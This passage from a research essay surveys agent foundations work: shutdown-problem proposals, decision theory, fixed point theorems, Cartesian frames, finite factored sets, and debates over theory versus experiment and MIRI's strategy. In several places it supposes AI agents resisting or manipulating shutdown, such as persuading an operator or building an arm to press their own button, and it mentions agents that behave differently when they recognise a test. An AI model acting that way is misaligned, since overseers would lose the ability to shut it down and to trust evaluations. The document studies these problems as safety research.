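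Thorstad's main complaint is that the trained agent earns less than an ordinary one. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent plays the long game and gets 100, while the trained agent averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. It matters less for an assistant whose operators decide how long it runs, since they don't want it to keep itself running for the sake of the task.

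*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) drops the continuity axiom as well as completeness. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so an agent could rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any quantity of finished work.

Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to combine conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting these conditions are easy to shut down, and a method of training agents to meet them. The proof would assume that the agent has the required preferences. Successful training in a grid world is weak evidence that the same training would produce those preferences in a superintelligent agent.

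### Would a better decision theory make agents safer?

A language model learns whatever habits of choice earn reward in training, and its developers don't write a decision theory into it. The Open Philanthropy advisers' doubts about logic therefore apply to decision theory too. Decision theorists can still describe a trained model from outside, but its inconsistencies make the description less reliable.

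Another objection is that a capable agent could correct its own decision theory. Suppose an agent that reasons causally learns that it will play Newcomb's game next week. If the predictor will inspect its code tomorrow, the agent will rewrite itself today to take one box, because the predictor will then expect that choice and the agent's expected winnings will rise from $11,000 to $990,000. But if the predictor inspected the code yesterday, rewriting can't change the prediction, and the agent sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000. It corrects its reasoning only for predictions made after the change. Soares argues more generally that agents with bad counterfactuals would judge, by those same counterfactuals, that some of their flaws are not worth fixing. This is a good argument for getting the theory right before an agent starts to modify itself. But the flaw in this example costs the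 agent money and doesn't obviously endanger anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend functional decision theory because agents that follow it achieve more utility. If the utility function is wrong, following the theory makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

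## Is abstract mathematics such as category theory of use?

Logic, probability theory and decision theory deal with reasoning or choice. Some safety researchers also study topology, category theory and other branches of mathematics with no obvious connection to agents. They often follow Scott Garrabrant's advice to take the introductory class in every subfield and to learn the fixed point theorems. In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) says the two recommendations are nearly the same, because fixed point theorems appear throughout mathematics. He adds that the exercises "aren’t directly connected to AI safety".

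A fixed point is an input that a function leaves unchanged, such as 2 for f(x) = x/2 + 1. Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* divides the theorems into three kinds:

- Iterative theorems find the fixed point by applying the function repeatedly. Starting from 0, f gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.
- Topological theorems show only that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's theorem, which logical induction relies on, is one of them.
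- Diagonal theorems construct the fixed point by applying something to a description of itself.

### The diagonal argument as a fixed point theorem

Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone claims to have such a list, and it begins like this:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

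The diagonal is 0, 1, 0. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 1. If we continue this down the whole list, the new sequence differs from row 1 in place 1, row 2 in place 2, and so on, so it isn't in the list.

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, follows a 1969 paper by F. William Lawvere in treating this as a theorem about fixed points. Let f(m, n) be the entry in row m and place n, and let α be any rule for changing entries. The new sequence is g(n) = α(f(n, n)). If g were row k of the table, then in place k

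f(k, k) = g(k) = α(f(k, k))

so α would leave that entry unchanged. Either g is missing from the table or α has a fixed point. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so g is missing from Cantor's list.

In Gödel's case, g is in the table. Let T be a formal theory that includes arithmetic. The rows and columns are labeled with T's formulas about a number x, such as "x is even". Each formula has a code number. The entry in row H and column B is the sentence obtained by replacing x in H with B's code number. Sentences that T proves equivalent count as the same entry. Let α turn any sentence P into "T does not prove P".

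The changed diagonal then consists of sentences of the form "T does not prove the result of putting B's code number into B". Arithmetic can express all of them with one formula, G: "T does not prove the result of putting x into the formula with code number x". So the changed diagonal is row G, and the entry in row G and column G must be a fixed point of α. This entry is a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove this sentence". If T is consistent, T can't prove it, which is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

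The program `contrary` also comes from changing the diagonal of a table, in this case one that shows which programs stop on which texts. If `halts` existed, `contrary` would be a program with its own row in the table, so swapping "stops" and "loops" would have a fixed point.

The argument also applies to collections of agents that read each other's code and answer yes or no. No such collection contains every possible way of responding, because no member can say yes to exactly those agents that say no to themselves. If the agents answer with probabilities and only continuous responses count, the argument no longer rules out a complete collection, because any continuous rule for changing a probability leaves some value unchanged. For example, replacing p with 1 − p leaves 50% unchanged. *Fixed Points*, the series that includes the exercises, lists several posts on this kind of problem, including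 one that offers a solution.

Programs, proofs and agents share a common structure that explains why self-reference causes similar trouble in each. But for safety research, this structure has mostly yielded limits on what agents can know and proofs that certain ideal reasoners exist. FairBot's cooperation with its copy, which follows from Löb's theorem, is probably the closest thing to a useful guarantee.

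### Category theory for joining models

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the document behind ARIA's programme, Dalrymple expects people to eventually build auditable models of all the physical and social phenomena that human flourishing depends on. No single team could write such a model, so specialists would have to build the parts separately and join them. He lists work on "compositional world-modeling" among his sources, and many of the theory projects that ARIA funded used category theory for this purpose.

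A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow. In modelling, the objects can be kinds of quantity and the arrows can be models that turn one quantity into another. Suppose an electrician's model shows that a pump running on at most 240 volts delivers at most 5 litres a minute, and a plumber's model shows that an inflow of at most 5 litres a minute never makes the water tank overflow. Together, the models show that the tank won't overflow if the pump runs on at most 240 volts. If the electrician had worked in gallons, the first arrow would end at a different object, and the two models wouldn't combine until someone converted the units.

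Some properties of a system's parts don't carry over to the whole. Suppose two controllers each halve their own error every minute, and an engineer connects them so that each also adds the other's error to its own. If both errors start at 1, both are 1.5 after a minute and 2.25 after two, so the connected pair is unstable even though each controller is stable alone. Category theory gives an exact way to state which properties carry over, and a verifier could then check the parts separately for those properties. It can't make stability carry over, or reveal an influence that is missing from the descriptions of both parts.

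Category theory has a more modest use in Lawvere's theorem. For any table with at least two different entries, some rule α changes every entry, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point only for rules of a suitable kind. Yanofsky uses ordinary sets and functions to reach more readers, but says that stating exactly which rules qualify requires category theory.

ARIA has since shifted its programme towards cybersecurity. No published safety guarantee for an AI agent appears to rely on a world model joined in this way.

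### Cartesian frames

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. An embedded agent has no such clean boundary, and people can draw one in different places. For example, they can treat a company as one agent for some purposes and as a thousand employees for others.

Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames to describe such boundaries. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each state the environment might be in, and the resulting world as each entry. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) uses an agent that may or may not carry an umbrella, in rain or sun, and defines two terms:

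- The agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains.
- The agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches one of them wherever the fact is true and the other wherever it is false. With only the rows "umbrella" and "no umbrella", the agent can't observe the rain. If the table also has the rows "umbrella only in rain" and "umbrella only in sun", it can.

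If a third column represents a meteor that destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because it has no umbrella in any row of that column.

Garrabrant proves that an agent can't observe what it controls. Suppose an agent controls whether it has an umbrella. If it could also observe this, some row would match the "no umbrella" row wherever the agent has an umbrella and the "umbrella" row wherever it doesn't, which is impossible. This is the diagonal argument again. The proof also shows that the agent can't affect a fact it observes, whatever state the environment is in.

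The theorem implies that an agent that observes the press of a shutdown button in this sense can neither cause nor prevent it, but it would not help designers prove that safety property. To apply the theorem, they would first have to list all of the agent's options, including ways to distract or persuade the operator, and check that none of them affects the button. That check would itself prove the safety property.

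*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) develops a theory of subagents, representing an agent's choices as the rows of a matrix. An agent that commits itself to fewer options loses rows. A team member keeps her own choices as rows, while her teammates' choices become part of her environment. The paper proves that every subagent, as it defines the term, results from removing rows and then moving some choices into the environment. It raises but doesn't answer the question of how far a group can still act successfully when some members have different values from the group, which matters for systems made of many AI agents. The framework has no probabilities yet, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

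In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah described Cartesian frames as a way to think about agency and told readers not to expect a result such as a method for finding agents inside a neural network. "Cartesian Frames" presents the framework as a tool for philosophers and claims no safety result.

### Inferring time order from probabilities

An agent that predicts others can make it hard to tell what depends on what. AXRP's *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of an AI safety podcast, gives the example of a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's next move, which depends on the player's move. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, offers a way to infer from probabilities alone which of two things came first.

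Suppose a machine sends a digit down a noisy line. It sends a 1 in 80% of cases, and the line changes one digit in ten. An observer sees many pairs of digits, A and B, but doesn't know which was sent and which was received.

| | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 72% | 8% |
| A = 0 | 2% | 18% |

The digits differ 10% of the time whether A is 1 (8 times in 80) or 0 (2 times in 20). They differ about 3% of the time when B is 1 and about 31% when B is 0. So whether the digits differ is independent of A but not of B, which suggests that A came first and B is a noisy copy. A standard causal diagram containing only A and B would fit the table equally well with the arrow in either direction.

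A finite factored set describes every possible world as a combination of separate choices, called factors. Here the factors are which digit the machine sends and whether the line changes it. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. A's history contains only the first factor and B's contains both, so A counts as earlier because its history is part of B's. Garrabrant proves that two variables' histories share no factors exactly when the variables are independent whatever probabilities the factors have. He also proves a version for variables that are independent once something else is known.

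However, the observer has only one set of probabilities and must assume that any independence in it is not a coincidence. If the machine sent 1s and 0s equally often, whether the digits differ would be independent of both A and B, and the observer couldn't tell which came first. The method might one day help test whether a model's stated reasons came before its decision, but nobody appears to have used it to establish a safety property.

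### Dynamical systems

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. This definition is general enough to cover weather, computers and agents, so some agent foundations researchers hope to define agency in terms of dynamical systems. One idea is that an agent steers many starting states towards a few end states. For example, a thermostat can bring a room that starts anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees to between 19 and 21.

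Some rules make steering impossible. One such rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. After ten steps, starting points within a range of 0.001 have spread over the whole interval, and they don't gather in any small region. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about when a system mixes its states in this way. It is still hard to define agency as reaching the same place from many starting points, because a ball in a bowl does this too, and few people would call it an agent. The standard theories also mostly describe closed systems, so a researcher has to add inputs before an agent can act on one.

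Unlike the other frameworks, dynamical systems have produced safety proofs. The barrier-function proof that the car won't hit the lorry and the proof about the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X are both about dynamical systems. But these proofs rely on specific equations for cars and aircraft, with quantities that engineers can measure, and they neither need nor supply a general definition of agency.

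### Breadth and the selection effect

The argument for studying many branches of mathematics is that nobody yet knows which ones a theory of safe agents would need. Learning a branch's main concepts from an introductory course takes little time, and a researcher who doesn't know a concept is unlikely to notice where it would help. Logical induction combines ideas from logic, markets and topology, so someone trained in only one of them might not have found it.

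Garrabrant's advice is based on his own experience, though, and some work in this field needed advanced mathematics. Watanabe's singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry well beyond a first course, and Fallenstein and Kumar needed inaccessible cardinals. Breadth may help researchers find a promising idea, but someone often has to specialise to finish the work.

The hope that elegant mathematics will describe real agents is also separate from how broadly that mathematics applies. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, compares agent foundations to the theory of computation, which mathematicians worked out before anyone built a modern computer. A commenter replies that there is "a huge selection effect here". People remember the abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger part that didn't. Computation may also have been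 unusually easy to formalise, in which case it is a poor guide to agency.

The number of famous successes isn't enough to calculate how often abstract theories later prove useful, because the rate also depends on how many theories mathematicians developed. Twenty successes would be a rate of 20% if they developed 100 abstract theories, but 0.2% if they developed 10,000.

Another commenter replies that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a success rate doesn't measure how valuable the successes are. Turing machines and information theory might justify many failures. If one theory in 200 succeeds and is worth 1,000 times what an average theory costs to develop, the whole effort returns five times its cost. But nobody knows either number for theories of agency, and a high average return does little to help a developer who needs a particular proof by a particular date.

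The objection only slightly weakens the advice about introductory courses, which take little time and are useful for other work. It matters much more for someone deciding whether to spend years on a single framework because its mathematics is elegant. That person needs some evidence that the framework fits real agents, and past successes in other fields don't provide it.

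## Can mathematics answer these questions without experiments?

Researchers usually find out whether a theory fits real agents by testing it on some. Altair, who works on agent foundations at the research group Dovetail, finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help him. He compares being asked about his experiments to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems.

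He gave three reasons in August 2025:

- The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and current AI models don't show the behaviour in question.
- Building such an agent to experiment on would be too dangerous to justify whatever people learned from it.
- Researchers lack understanding, not data.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about data. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday experience fits many theories of matter. Altair thinks AI researchers already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and have to work out what follows from them. For example, they want to know what share of AI systems would seek power as a means to their other goals. He believes existing knowledge already determines the answers, just as axioms and definitions determine whether a conjecture is true.

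But people can know the laws without being able to derive their consequences. The rules of arithmetic determine the trillionth digit of π, yet someone still has to calculate it. Wang and Murfet knew exactly how they would train their bracket networks, but they had to train a hundred of them to learn that most would count brackets instead of checking the nesting. Mateusz Bagiński similarly suggests in a comment on Altair's post that agents may resemble other complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

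Theorists can also learn from observation what to explain. Bagiński's example is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern by measuring animals. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

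### The comparison with computation

Altair takes the theory of computation as the model for his field. In 1936, before electronic computers existed, Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine can do the work of any other, given the right instructions. Altair adds that researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

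Once Turing had the right definition of computation, he could prove things about all computers without examining any, because computation doesn't depend on what the computer is made of. Altair expects that agency doesn't depend on what the agent is made of either, though he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects describe agency.

Turing's theorems would have mattered little if his definition of computation had been wrong, but there were two good reasons to trust it. He based it on what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, so he could check it against a real example. Alonzo Church and others also proposed very different-looking definitions, which all turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Definitions of agency haven't converged like this. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an agent if agency means steering many starting states towards one end state, but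 as a Cartesian frame the same ball has only one row, meaning one available choice, so it controls nothing.

Altair's most detailed critic, an anonymous commenter, suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalise, and points to ideas such as consciousness that seem to make sense but that nobody has managed to formalise. The agreement among the 1930s definitions of computation supports this suspicion, since few other concepts have definitions that agree so closely.

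Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Two commenters replied that, as far as they knew, Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics: whether some procedure can decide if any given logical statement is provable. Altair welcomed the correction, which makes Turing a weaker precedent for agent foundations, because researchers in that field need a theory of a particular technology before companies finish building it.

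### Agents that already exist

The anonymous critic says that researchers already have two kinds of agent to study. People are generally intelligent and pursue goals some of the time. Current AI models are less capable, but anyone can run them repeatedly at little cost. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous system. The critic also says that theorists lack data on how far, and in which respects, real systems behave like agents.

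Altair replied that by "experiments" he meant things like training networks, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. So the two disagree partly about when to start testing. Altair risks spending those years on the wrong definition when an early experiment might have exposed the mistake.

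Altair's premise that nothing suitable exists to study is weaker now than when he wrote. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a whole bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which required it to keep to a goal over many steps and correct its own mistakes.

Researchers have also tested ideas from decision theory on language models, as in the experiments on consistent preferences and resistance to shutdown. Nobody could have derived the results from the theorems alone.

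These results may not carry over to a superintelligent agent, especially one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. No publicly known system is superintelligent or designs its successors without human help, so Altair's premise still holds for such agents. His point about danger is also strongest for them. But companies build more capable agents every year without waiting for theorists, and studying an agent that someone has built anyway adds little to the danger.

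Answers to some of Altair's questions need to be tested on real systems. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he asks how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent. An answer could help with safety evaluations, and the obvious way to check it is to try it on systems whose behaviour people already know well.

### String theory and the historical record

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compares agent foundations to string theory. String theorists study energies and moments in the early universe that no experiment can reach, and Showell thinks agent foundations researchers avoid testing in the same way by reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked to see some of those predictions.

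Cole Wyeth used Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run, to predict how existing language models would behave. The ideal predictor is good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs, and Wyeth expected language models to be reasonably good at this too, without extra training for the task. He reports that they apparently are, though he calls the evidence loose. The evidence concerns the models' predictions, not their goals or choices.

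The comparison with string theory is too harsh in one way. AI agents are getting more capable and will allow tests that are impossible today, while particle accelerators are nowhere near the energies string theorists need. But agent foundations has no measured constants to match, whereas string theorists, as the commenter Mitchell Porter notes, can try to calculate the known masses of particles, although this is hard.

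The anonymous critic also argues that research without regular feedback from experiments has almost always failed. A commenter called aysja replied with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that a gene would be an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure without exact repetition. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them.

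Both have a point. Schrödinger published his idea in 1944, but Watson and Crick relied on X-ray images to find the structure of DNA in 1953. Einstein started from the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had been testing for decades. Scientists have often made progress for years without new experiments, but they have seldom been able to rely on the results until someone tested them.

Altair gives the example of nuclear physics, where he says physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But they had measured beforehand how readily neutrons split uranium, and later designers still made serious mistakes. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, largely because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. They learned from the explosion that this assumption, which would have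 been a premise in a safety proof, was false.

How much physics can teach us here depends on whether agency has simple laws. The AI researcher Richard Ngo once contrasted planetary motion, which turned out to follow a simple mathematical rule, with start-up success, where elegant equations would depend on unjustified simplifications. He warned against assuming that intelligence is like planetary motion. He has since changed his mind and thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

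### How theory can help without numbers

In *How theory can help AI safety*, written for Dovetail's wiki, Altair does not expect agent foundations to let engineers calculate a solution directly, as Newton's laws let them calculate the path of a cannonball. But a theory can be useful in other ways.

Mathematics can show that something is possible. The equation E = mc² suggested that matter contains an enormous amount of energy, which gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further. Turing's work showed that engineers could build one general machine instead of a separate machine for each task. Similarly, a mathematical description of a corrigible agent would give AI developers something to aim for.

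Theory can also rule out a whole approach. Chaos theory, for example, gives a strong reason not to try forecasting the weather a month ahead. But meteorologists still need observations to find out how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere.

Rough comparisons can be enough for a decision. If doubling the input makes one program take four times as long and another eight times as long, a programmer with large inputs will usually choose the first without calculating either running time. Altair expects agent foundations to produce results of this kind. For example, he hopes for a training method that produces corrigible agents with a probability above zero. That probability could still be as low as one in a billion, so developers would also need a lower limit on it, which he leaves to later work.

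Nearly all his successful examples come from physics and computing. The best candidate in AI is probably debate. Theorists set the target, but only experiments revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the theorem did not cover because it assumed unlimited computing power.

Research on shutdown has also moved from theory to experiment, with the grid-world agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to follow Thornley's proposal.

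Neither line of work is known to have changed how a leading developer builds its main models. Altair also acknowledges that some of the most important theorems are missing. No theorem establishes how badly the future would go if a powerful agent maximised a slightly wrong utility function, though many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on this. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the existing arguments for extinction risk as conceptual and aims to formalise them.

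### Will theory come too late?

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to research that involved much more engineering, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by MIRI's chief executive. By December 2020 Soares judged that this research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's history is therefore poor evidence that practical research works better than mathematics, since its leaders lost hope in the more practical programme as well.

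According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky and Soares had also become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations would produce significant results soon enough, because AI was advancing so quickly. The agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June to work independently. Its members had to find their own funding, and Demski set up a donation page, as he explains in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

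MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for about two years. But it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was going "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it wanted governments to suspend research on the most advanced AI. MIRI (2025) describes its main work since about 2022 as raising the alarm. Its projects now include AI StopWatch, a commentary on AI news for general readers (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

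This change was based more on a judgement about timing than on the quality of the mathematics. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

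A commenter on the 2024 strategy update argues that MIRI gave up too early, estimating that only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them share the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, until Einstein showed they didn't need it. Conceptual progress can therefore come suddenly after a long period when nothing seems to work, but we can't predict from this when a breakthrough will come.

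Other defenders of mathematical work point out that nobody knows when superintelligent agents will arrive. Theory has a better chance if they take decades, and if they arrive within a few years, most other approaches will probably fail too. Suppose a theory needs 20 years and there is a 20% chance that such agents take longer than that. The theory then has at most a 20% chance of being ready in time, which could still justify a small field. The field also takes few resources from other work, since mathematicians need few computers and many of them would be less useful training large models. Methods that control AI systems about as capable as people may stop working for superintelligent ones, so a theory may be needed even if current methods succeed for a while.

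MIRI calls for a halt, and a long one would give theorists the time they lack, which seems to strengthen this case. When a reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't support research for use during a pause, a MIRI employee replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, though its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people shouldn't try to align superintelligent AI at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

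### Can AI theorem provers speed up the theory?

AI systems that prove theorems could shorten the wait. One commenter on the newsletter wanted agent foundations to be ready for a period in which AI can do much of the research. But proofs may not take most of the time. Altair says that work done before there is a theorem is thrown away even more often than finished theorems are. Suppose a theory of corrigible agents would take 20 years, with 15 spent on finding the right definitions and 5 on proofs. An AI that did all the proofs instantly would only cut the total to 15 years. To cut it to seven and a half, AI would also have to halve the time spent on definitions.

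A prover can indirectly help theorists with definitions by deriving absurd consequences from bad ones, which the theorists can then reject. Soares and colleagues found a fault in utility indifference by working out that the agent would build an arm to press its own button. But a definition can have no absurd consequences and still fail to describe what people want. A proof checker can't detect that, so people still have to judge the definition even if an AI proposes it. Developers of more capable agents can also use the same AI systems to speed up their own work, which may leave theorists less time.
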